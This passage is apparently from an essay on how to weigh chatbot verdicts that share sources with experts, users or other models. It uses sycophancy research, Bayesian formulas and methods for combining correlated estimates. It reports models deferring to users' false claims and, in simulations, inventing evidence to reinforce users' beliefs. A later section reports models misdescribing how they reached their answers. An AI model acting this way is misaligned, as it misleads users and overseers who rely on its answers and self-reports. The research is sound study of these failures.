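The raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions were therefore about as accurate as those who didn't, but less independent of Sonnet. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, they would have agreed with Sonnet on 82% of them, compared with 72% for the other raters. When a rater and Sonnet agreed, their answer would have been right 66% of the time instead of 69%. A user who saw only the two final answers could not have noticed the difference.

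The researchers could not confirm that raters were randomly assigned to the separate groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with could search on the factual questions. But the raters' choices suggest that the advice itself mattered. On two question sets, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they seem to have found the same wrong answer convincing.

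Some experts now consult AI before they judge, though it is hard to say how many. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis, so recent human forecasts may no longer be fully independent of AI forecasts. Spiro's test found no clear sign of this influence, but its data ended in early 2023.

The same uncertainty now affects research on human judgement. Shi and colleagues told raters not to use outside help for one question set, but the other instructions they examined didn't clearly say whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* considers whether some of its human answers came from chatbots, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. If enough participants use chatbots, studies will overstate how many of the same mistakes people and models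 make independently.

People who move towards the same model's answers usually move towards each other's too. Suppose the errors of ten doctors correlate at 0.1, which makes their opinions equivalent to 5.3 independent votes by the formula in an earlier section. If they all consult one chatbot and the correlation rises to 0.4, their opinions are equivalent to only 2.2. Their consensus would then be weaker evidence than it looked, even if each doctor had become more accurate.

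Experts can limit this by forming a view before they see the AI's. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they received its search results and evidence but not its verdict. A dermatologist could, for example, ask a chatbot for studies of a drug's side effects without discussing the diagnosis. If the patient later asks the same chatbot for a diagnosis, the doctor's own diagnosis will at least not have come from it.

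## When the answer reflects the user's own view

A patient who suspects psoriasis may mention this to a chatbot, which may then agree partly because she mentioned it. Such sycophancy leads to double counting even when no expert is involved, because the patient's own suspicion, repeated by the chatbot, looks like a second opinion.

### How a user's view gets into the question

The plainest way for users to convey their own view is to state it, as in "I think this is psoriasis". A leading question has a similar effect. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examined real health conversations with chatbots, found that people often ask leading questions when they want a treatment recommendation. The view can also be an unstated assumption. In an example from *ELEPHANT* (2025), someone asks how to approach a difficult coworker, and a chatbot may simply accept that the coworker is difficult. Similarly,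 a patient who asks which cream is best for her psoriasis has supplied the diagnosis herself.

Earlier conversations and stored memory can reveal a user's view even when the question doesn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented people and designed to tempt a model into agreeing. It counted agreement only when the message called for a correction or a qualification. Placing a profile of the person just before the message raised this agreement rate by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different person, while a long analytical text on other matters lowered it slightly. Starting a new conversation may therefore not remove this influence if the chatbot also keeps notes about its user.

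### What agreement is worth if the model sometimes repeats the user

Suppose a model on its own judges yes-or-no claims correctly 80% of the time, but in half of all cases it repeats the user's view instead. A user tells it that h is true. If she is right, it agrees in the half of cases where it repeats her view and in 80% of the other half, so the probability of agreement is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If she is wrong, it still agrees whenever it repeats her view, but in only 20% of the other half, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If her confidence in h was 50%, it should rise to 60%, whereas agreement from the same model without this bias would raise it to 80%.

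The model's disagreement is as informative as an unbiased model's. It can disagree only when it uses its own judgement, so it disagrees with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if she is right and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if she is wrong. The ratio is 1/4, so her confidence should fall to 20%.

In general, if the model judges correctly with probability q and repeats the user with probability r,

**ratio for agreement = (r + (1 − r)q) / (r + (1 − r)(1 − q))**

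**ratio for disagreement = (1 − q) / q**

The repetition rate r cancels out of the second ratio. In the first, a higher r moves the result closer to 1. A model that always repeats its user is a non-discriminating reflector of her, like the guru's followers.

The formula assumes that the model repeats the user's view equally often whether she is right or wrong. A user who is right may give better reasons, so the model could repeat her view more often. If it does so in 60% of cases when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise a 50% belief that she is right to 64%, and its disagreement should lower it to 14%. But users' mistakes may also be popular ones that the model readily repeats. If the two rates are reversed, agreement raises the belief only to 56% and disagreement lowers it only to 27%, so disagreement does become weaker evidence in that case.

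### How often models give way

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

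Newer models differ widely in how often they adopt a user's answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models difficult multiple-choice questions along with a user's claim that contradicted the answer each model would otherwise have given. The user was right on half the questions and the model on the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

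These percentages can stand in for r, because repeating the user's view changes the model's answer only when it would otherwise have disagreed. If a model judges yes-or-no claims correctly 80% of the time on its own and r is 21%, its agreement should raise confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%. If r is 78%, agreement should raise confidence only to 54%. The rates may be lower in ordinary use, because Shapira and colleagues chose wrong answers that another model had found especially plausible.

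Both models deferred even more often to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 did so 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. If a patient tells a chatbot what her dermatologist said and asks whether it agrees, a 98% rate gives its agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so she learns almost nothing from it about whether the dermatologist is right.

### Is human approval to blame?

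The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on human ratings rewards agreement. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

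A small preference can still grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on ratings increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Developers often produce the scores with a *reward model*, a program trained to predict human raters' preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they otherwise scored correctly. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions.

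Other evidence suggests that ratings are not the main cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but the difference was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and it was often largest where the user was right. One exception was in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, where the difference was 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter.

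*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tracked sycophancy in three small open models through their training. Developers usually train a model on example conversations first, then on preference ratings. After the first stage, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the second. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Larger models may behave differently. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found that the preference stage increased the effect of a user's stated preference from 19 points to 42 in a 32-billion-parameter open model.

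Shapira and colleagues think researchers have overemphasised approval-seeking as a cause of sycophancy. In their view, sycophancy is mostly a side effect of models' useful tendency to revise their answers based on what a message contains. When they told models that only a fact-checking grader would see the answer, and never the user, the models followed the user's false claims about as often as before. This is hard to explain if sycophancy is only a way to win the user's approval. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so general openness to new information can't be the whole explanation.

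### Updating on answers that follow one's own guess

The formula covers a single answer from a model whose tendencies the user knows. Two recent papers analyze whole conversations in which the user doesn't know those tendencies.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it. Every example may be genuine, but the chatbot has chosen them to match her guess, and she assumes it chose them at random. Suppose she is trying to work out the rule that produced the numbers 2, 4, 6. She is torn between "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers", and she tells the chatbot the first. It offers 8, 10, 12 as another sequence that obeys the rule. If only one in ten random sequences of even numbers goes up by two, she will think this example ten times as likely under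 her guess as under the other rule, and her confidence will rise from 50% to 91%. A second such example will raise it to 99%. She should have stayed at 50%, because the chatbot would have offered the same examples under either rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let d₀ be what users have seen before the conversation and d₁ the chatbot's example. If users pick their guesses in proportion to how probable they think each one is, then

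average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

Users grow more confident whether they guessed right or wrong, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. This is because the examples turn up exactly as often as users would expect from their own beliefs, and on average such evidence cannot shift a Bayesian's beliefs in any direction. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the true rule and gradually move everyone towards it.

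In a test of this idea, 557 people tried to discover the rule "all three numbers must be even" with help from GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, they saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
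| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The comparison with random sequences is striking but less certain, because Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned it and more people in the random-sequence group didn't give a final rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group). The task was also a short game that nobody had strong opinions about.

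Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user starts with an even belief about some claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and she voices each side as often as her current belief warrants. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π it gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random. She then updates by Bayes' rule. (π plays much the same part as r in the formula above, except that the chatbot supplies evidence instead of a verdict.)

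Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was noticeably more common even when π was 0.1, and it happened in half of the conversations when π was 1. The user's early opinions lean one way by chance, the chatbot's replies strengthen her belief in that side, and she then voices it more often. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still select which facts to mention.

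The users in these simulations calculate ideally but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that it may be sycophantic and estimates π as she goes. She was misled much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values she soon noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot limited to true facts misled her more than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

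If this second user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct and she starts out 50% confident, she will become 99% confident of something false at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the values of π that she thought possible. This is because the evidence she sees multiplies the odds on a false claim by 1 on average, so it can multiply them by 99 in at most one conversation in 99. Most of the danger in the model comes from not allowing for sycophancy at all.

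### Whether people discount agreement they have prompted

Most people don't seem to discount an AI's answer enough when it reflects their own view. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked with a sycophantic model trusted its competence and integrity more than other participants trusted a less agreeable one. Batista and Griffiths cite a separate experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, yet people rated its answers as better.

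Noticing the sycophancy helps only some people. Chandra and colleagues review several studies in which some users who noticed it became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even welcome. The researchers also describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during long conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him but kept believing it.

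Someone can like a chatbot and still give its agreement little weight, so higher trust isn't quite the same as failing to discount that agreement. A more direct test would give the same answer to people who had already stated that view and people who had asked neutrally, then compare how far their beliefs moved. Batista and Griffiths' experiment comes closest to this. Participants grew more confident even though they had just typed in the hypothesis that the examples confirmed.

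### Asking without giving the view away

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues measured how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two of these models graded the answers for sycophancy. Answers to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher than answers to the questions, which scored close to zero. Sycophancy was higher when a statement began with "I believe that" than when it was plain, and highest when it began with "I am convinced that".

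Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Having one model rewrite the statement and another answer the question without seeing the original reduced it further. But the grades covered flattery and tone as well as agreement, and none of the questions had a clear right answer. The study therefore shows that models give less ingratiating replies to questions than to statements, but not how much more accurate their verdicts are.

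Even a question without a stated opinion can favour one answer. Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices between two options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and asked about each option in turn. A model that always picked one of the two would answer yes half the time. When asked "Is Luna the better choice?", models answered yes 48% of the time on average. They answered yes 31% of the time when the question listed both names and 71% of the time when it was "Should I go with Luna?", so many models must have approved both options in that last wording. A patient who asks "Could this be psoriasis?" may get a yes that she would also have got if she had asked about eczema. Asking for the likely causes, without naming one, avoids this. A user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) similarly recommends asking about a food's benefits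 and drawbacks instead of whether it is an allergen.

Even an open question may reflect her own view. If she has read about psoriasis, she may describe the silvery scales and forget to mention the new soap that started the itching. A photograph or a complete list of symptoms would help.

She can also test whether her view affects the answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash up straight after dinner, and labels the same position first as "my" opinion and then as "their" opinion. A model whose answer depends only on the content should support the position equally under both labels. The patient could suggest psoriasis in one new conversation and eczema in another, with memory switched off. If the chatbot agrees both times, she has learned nothing about the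 rash. If it says psoriasis both times, suggesting eczema didn't change its answer, so she can give the verdict as much weight as an unbiased one.

### Models that push back

Developers now train models against sycophancy. Parikh notes that OpenAI added a training signal for this after it withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. If such training goes too far, a model may contradict its users whether they are right or wrong, and its disagreement is then weaker evidence, just as a sycophantic model's agreement is. The table again assumes a model that judges correctly 80% of the time and a user who thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false.

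| What the model does with the user's view | Her belief if it agrees | Her belief if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 20% |
| Repeats it in half of cases | 60% | 20% |
| Contradicts it in half of cases | 80% | 40% |
| Repeats it in a quarter and contradicts it in another quarter | 65% | 35% |

One model can have both faults, depending on the wording. In Parikh's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes to 48% of questions in the form "Is Luna the better choice?" The figure fell to 20% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 96% for "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" If it changed its answers to factual questions in the same proportions, regardless of the truth, a no after "right?" should lower a 50% belief only to 42%, and a yes after "I've settled on" should raise it only to 51%. Parikh's questions had no correct answers, and some of the no answers may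 have been refusals to choose, so the 42% and 51% are only illustrations.

Many recent models agree less after "right?" than after the plain question. The 35 whose agreement fell significantly all agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated a settled preference. They also agreed more when the user sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). This looks more like a learned reaction to one kind of phrase than independence from the user's opinion.

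A model can also be too stubborn. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy made models less willing to accept either a user's suggestion or a reliable source's correction. A stubborn model's disagreement still reflects its own judgement, but that judgement may leave out evidence it should have used. For example, a chatbot might resist evidence by keeping its first diagnosis of eczema after the patient reports that a biopsy found psoriasis.

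## How to combine verdicts that share sources

When a doctor and two chatbots all tell a patient she has psoriasis, she has to decide how confident to be in the diagnosis. Without a method for combining verdicts, people often count the same evidence more than once. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers have worked out several methods that avoid this, but each requires information she may not have.

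### What people do with repeated sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked 240 people to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. On a scale from 0 to 100, they were 15 points more confident of improvement than people who had read one article on each side. Others read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. They were 13 points more confident than that same comparison group, almost the same effect as with four experts.

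The readers had noticed the repetition. The result was the same among those who correctly identified every source, and asking people to name the sources before rating their confidence made little difference. In another version of the experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources were more believable than articles citing the same one. Among these people, confidence rose by 20 points with different sources and by 14 points with a repeated source. Yousif and colleagues found no significant difference between these increases, but each group had only about 40 people, so the gap could be real.

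Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. If four journalists all choose to cite the same economist, she may be unusually good, which is Coady's argument about followers who know whom to trust. To rule this out, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays about a Swedish tax by students who had no special knowledge of it. Confidence rose by 12 points with different sources and by 11 with a repeated one. But when the question was whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, several reports that relied on a single witness raised confidence by only 4 points, compared with 23 for reports from different witnesses. People apparently understand that repeating one witness's account adds no new evidence, but they don't apply this to expert opinion.

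Later studies suggest that the illusion of consensus is real but has limits. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) gives one limit in its title. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 Americans judged 60 claims from mock social-media posts, and most were insensitive to whether the posts shared their sources. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), people saw up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four posts, citing a different expert each time had raised confidence no more than citing the same one repeatedly. Beyond that, confidence kept rising with each new expert but levelled off when the posts kept citing the same one. A patient who consults only two or three chatbots may therefore be in the range where people discount repetition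 least.

Unlike these readers, participants in Enke and Zimmermann's (2019) *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* could calculate exactly how much a repeated source was worth. They earned money for accurately estimating the number of items in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers each produced an estimate, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three: 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group knew how the computers had produced the averages and could work back to the original numbers, so the best estimate for both groups was 7.75. Averaging 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 instead gives 9.88, because this gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight rather than 25%. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the averages.

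The mistake cost participants almost half of what they could typically earn for accuracy, yet tripling the payments barely reduced it. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 with ordinary payments and 0.65 with tripled ones, on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median fell to 0 when there were only two computers and one average, but it was 0.25 when the same two computers' estimates reached people through more messages. Most people also answered correctly when they worked with both the original numbers and the averages, which drew their attention to the difference. They could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed the overlap. It is harder to notice with chatbots, because patients don't see the separate pieces of evidence behind the answers.

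AI systems can make the same mistake when they read each other's reports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of AI agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

### Three models that agree

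Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no claims, and all three label a claim h true. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, each one multiplies the odds on h by 4. A user who starts at even odds should therefore reach odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence.

Now suppose that with probability c the models share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they judge separately. Then

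P(all three say h | h) = 0.8c + 0.8³(1 − c)

P(all three say h | not h) = 0.2c + 0.2³(1 − c)

If c is 0.77, these probabilities are 0.734 and 0.156. Their ratio is about 4.7, so the user should be 82.5% confident. One model alone would give her odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, so the other two add only 2.5 percentage points.

In this example, c equals the error correlation between any two of the models. For illustration, it is set to 0.77, the average correlation Spiro found among three forecasting models. That figure probably overstates their dependence and may not apply to other questions. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

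| Probability that the models share one answer | Odds on h when all three say h | Confidence in h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.391 (the correlation among Kohli's nine models) | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.77 | 4.7 to 1 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A 5% chance that three models share an answer is enough to halve the odds that their unanimous verdict is right. If each model is wrong on a fifth of questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.8% of questions. A shared answer that comes up 5% of the time and is also wrong a fifth of the time adds another 1%.

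Adding models doesn't help much either. If c is 0.77 and a hundred models all say h, the odds fall back to 4 to 1. A hundred models that judged separately, each with a 20% chance of error, would almost never be unanimous, so unanimity shows that they shared an answer. A two-to-one split can occur only when the three models judged separately, and it also gives odds of 4 to 1. Real models can share part of their reasoning instead of all or none of it, so these results are idealized. But they show why a user can't judge the strength of a consensus by counting chatbots.

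### Tracing verdicts to their sources

The most direct way to avoid double counting is to find the evidence behind each verdict and count each piece once. Suppose a doctor relies on an examination with a likelihood ratio of 3 and a clinical guideline with a ratio of 2. One chatbot relies on the same guideline and a drug trial with a ratio of 2, and another relies only on that trial. If the patient starts at even odds, the doctor's evidence supports odds of 6 to 1, the first chatbot's 4 to 1 and the second's 2 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 48 to 1, or 98% confidence, but it counts the guideline and the trial twice. If the three pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, counting each once gives 3 × 2 × 2, or 12 to 1, which is 92% confidence.

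This requires each verdict to come with its evidence, whereas Danny passed on only his conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* proposes that AI systems record which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A later reader could then see that two reports repeat the same interpretation, and could correct both if its premise turned out to be false. When a chatbot searches the web, the links in its answer can serve the same purpose.

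Tracing a verdict back to a model's training text is much harder. Most leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for its OLMo models, released OLMoTrace in 2025, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. A match shows where the model could have learned the wording, but the model might have given the same answer without that document, and the tool misses paraphrased sources. Researchers can also use influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had been missing from the training data. For large models, these calculations are approximate and take a lot of computation, and they also require access to the training data.

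Asking the model where it got its belief is easier but unreliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In another Anthropic study from that year, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, although its internal calculation worked differently. Newer models may report hints more often, but a hint is in the prompt, and a model has no list of the documents it learned a fact from. It can still name a plausible source, just as it can name a plausible diagnosis, because people have written about both.

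Hiding chatbots' answers from each other isn't enough to make their verdicts independent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of models that could see each other's replies with groups that couldn't. Without the replies, agreement collapsed among models in chat mode but barely fell among models in reasoning mode. On an altered version of the task, near-total agreement was mostly on wrong answers. The reasoning models must have had something else in common, but we can't tell what it was from their agreement alone.

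Even complete disclosure might not be enough. Pilditch and colleagues point out that working back to everyone's original evidence in a large network quickly becomes impractical, even if someone knows all the connections and everyone reasons perfectly.

### Learning from past questions

Counting past answers can show how much one model adds to the experts, and it also works for a panel. Researchers count how often each combination of verdicts occurs among true claims and among false claims. The ratio of the two frequencies is that combination's likelihood ratio, which already accounts for any dependence between the verdicts.

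The number of possible combinations of answers grows fast as models are added. Three models that answer yes or no can produce eight combinations, and nine can produce 512, most of which will appear rarely or never in a test of a thousand questions. Researchers therefore tend to summarise the dependence between models in a few numbers, such as the average error correlation, from which they can calculate the panel's effective number of votes.

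Kohli tested whether better ways of counting votes could make up for shared errors. If the nine models had made the same kinds of error independently, their majority would have been right on about 94% of the main set of questions. It was actually right on 72%. The methods Kohli tried included giving more weight to accurate models and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

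Those methods weight the models but don't directly represent what they have in common. Kohli also cites a method that does, called CARE, which reduced the error of combined answers by up to 25%. More importantly for someone deciding what to believe, a record of past errors is useful even when it can't improve the panel's answers. A user who knows that Kohli's models were wrong in 9% of unanimous cases can be 91% confident in their next unanimous answer to a similar question, instead of almost certain.

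The record may not apply to a different kind of question. Kohli's panel was worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three sets of questions, which suggests the dependence is fairly stable. But the shortfall in accuracy ranged from 22 percentage points on the first set to under 8 on another, and all three sets tested judgements about short texts. The record also goes out of date when a company replaces its model. The new version may have learned from a rival's answers, or had much more training on checkable problems, and its errors could then overlap with everyone else's either more or less than before.

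### Winkler's model for dependent experts

In 1981 Robert Winkler published a way to combine estimates from experts whose errors are correlated. His model treats the errors as normally distributed around zero. It needs the typical size of each source's errors and the correlation between every pair. For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and error correlation r, the weight on the first source's estimate is

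(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and the second source has the rest of the weight. More than two sources require matrix algebra, but the principle is the same: choose the weights that make the expected squared error of the combined estimate as small as possible.

Suppose dermatologists estimate that a cream helps 60% of patients, and two chatbots say the same. Each source has a typical error of 5 percentage points. The chatbots' errors correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.4 with the dermatologists'. Winkler's model gives the dermatologists 45% of the weight and each chatbot 27%. The combined estimate is 60%, with a typical error of 4.1 points. With only one chatbot, the error would be 4.2 points, so the second adds almost nothing. Someone who assumed the three sources were independent would calculate a typical error of 2.9 points.

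If the second chatbot gives 50% instead, the combined estimate falls to about 57%. The typical error stays at 4.1 points because this version of the model calculates it only from the correlations and the sizes of the errors, which the user assumes she knows. This is a weakness because a surprising disagreement should make her doubt those figures. She can treat the correlations as uncertain too, so that a large disagreement increases the estimated error.

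The model can also give a source a negative weight. Suppose a chatbot's typical error is 10 points, the dermatologists' is 5, and their errors correlate at 0.7. If the dermatologists say 60% and the chatbot says 70%, the combined estimate is 58%, below both. The chatbot tends to exaggerate the dermatologists' errors, so when its figure is higher than theirs, theirs is probably a little too high as well. This adjustment can be correct, but the weight becomes positive if the correlation is below 0.5, and a correlation estimated from a small set of old questions isn't reliable enough to justify it.

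### When nobody knows the correlation

Engineers have this problem when vehicles or sensors pass estimates around a network. One vehicle's estimate of its position may return to it through two others, which makes it look like fresh evidence. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method called *covariance intersection* that avoids overconfidence without anyone knowing the correlation. For two estimates of a single number with variances V₁ and V₂, it sets

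1 / combined variance = w / V₁ + (1 − w) / V₂

where w is between 0 and 1. If the sources were independent, the formula would be 1/V₁ + 1/V₂, so the important change is that the weights add up to 1 instead of 2.

Covariance intersection is safe because it doesn't understate the variance of the combined estimate. For example, if two sources each have variance V and their errors correlate at r, the average of their estimates has variance V(1 + r)/2. This is never more than V, which is the variance covariance intersection gives whatever r is.

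A similar rule for yes-or-no claims takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. In the earlier example, the doctor's evidence supported odds of 6 to 1 and the first chatbot's supported 4 to 1, and both included a guideline worth a factor of 2. Multiplying the odds gives 24 to 1, which counts the guideline twice; the correct answer is 12 to 1. An equally weighted average of the logarithms gives √(6 × 4), or about 4.9 to 1. This counts the guideline once, but it gives only half weight to the doctor's examination and to the trial, even though neither was double-counted.

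The method is safe, but as a result agreement between sources adds nothing. In the cream example, two chatbots that agree would leave the estimate at 60%, with a typical error of 5 points. If one of them estimates 50% instead, the combined estimate can be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on the weights, and the method gives no reason to prefer one value. For a single number, minimising the variance means using only the most precise source. Pilditch and colleagues criticise a similar rule from the study of argument, which makes a conclusion as strong as its strongest independent support. Under that rule, one witness would count for as much as the same witness joined by thousands of others who are only slightly less reliable.

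Covariance intersection is more useful when sources are good at different things. Suppose the dermatologists' typical error is 5 points for how often the cream works and 10 points for how often it irritates the skin, while a chatbot's is 10 points and 5 points. With equal weights, the combined estimate has a typical error of 6.3 points on both questions. If the sources were independent, the error would be 4.5 points.

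The guarantee also requires that no source understate its typical error. If a chatbot's typical error is stated as 5 points but is really 15, the combined estimate can be overconfident, whatever the correlation is.

### Evidence in proportion to surprise

Winkler's model needs every correlation, and covariance intersection needs none but ignores too much. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes something in between. He accepts the general form of Bayes' rule for dependent opinions, but a person can seldom specify all the probabilities it requires, so he recommends a simpler formula by the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

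new confidence = old confidence + λ₂(c₂ − μ₂) + λ₃(c₃ − μ₃) + …

Here c₂ is the confidence a second person reports, and μ₂ is the confidence she expected that person to report. The number λ₂ measures how much independent insight the second person adds. The later terms do the same for other people, given those already counted.

In Mulligan's example, three professional bettors with equally good records each give a horse called Judy's Lightning an 80% chance of winning. Two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. One of the two who go by looks wants to know how much her colleagues' agreement should affect her confidence. If she averages the three opinions, her confidence stays at 80%, as though the mathematician's opinion added no information. If she multiplies the odds, either colleague's opinion raises it to 94%, even though one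 of them judges almost exactly as she does. Under Mulligan's formula, her confidence changes only if a colleague's opinion differs from what she expected. She expected the other bettor who goes by looks to say 80%, so that opinion has no effect. She expected the mathematician to say only 40%, and she sets λ, the weight on the difference, at 0.3 for him, so her confidence rises to 0.80 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 92%.

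Much of that increase comes from the 40%, which Mulligan assumes. If she had expected the mathematician to say 70%, her confidence would have risen only to 83%. The formula is therefore only as precise as the user's expectations, but to use it she has to consider the right question, which is what she would have predicted before asking.

For a chatbot's yes-or-no verdict, she can calculate these quantities from past questions. Suppose the experts are right on 90% of questions of a certain kind, and a model agrees with them on 95% of the questions they get right and 60% of those they get wrong. It therefore agrees with them on 91.5% of all the questions. If we count agreement as 1 and dissent as 0, μ is 0.915 and λ is about 0.405. Confidence in the experts' answer should rise from 90% to 93% when the model agrees and fall to 53% when it dissents. Dissent changes confidence much more than agreement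 does because the model was very likely to agree anyway.

### An expert consensus and two models

Suppose the user asks two such models about a claim that the experts accept. She starts out 90% confident in the claim, and she leaves her own opinion out of the question so that she doesn't also have to discount for sycophancy. The table shows how confident she should then be in the experts' answer. In every row but one, each model agrees with the experts on 95% of the questions the experts get right. The other figures are invented to show what changes the result.

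| What the models are like | Both agree with the experts | One agrees and one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Both repeat the experts, apart from random lapses | 90% | 90% |
| Each dissents on 40% of the experts' mistakes, and the second copies the first | 93% | (cannot happen) |
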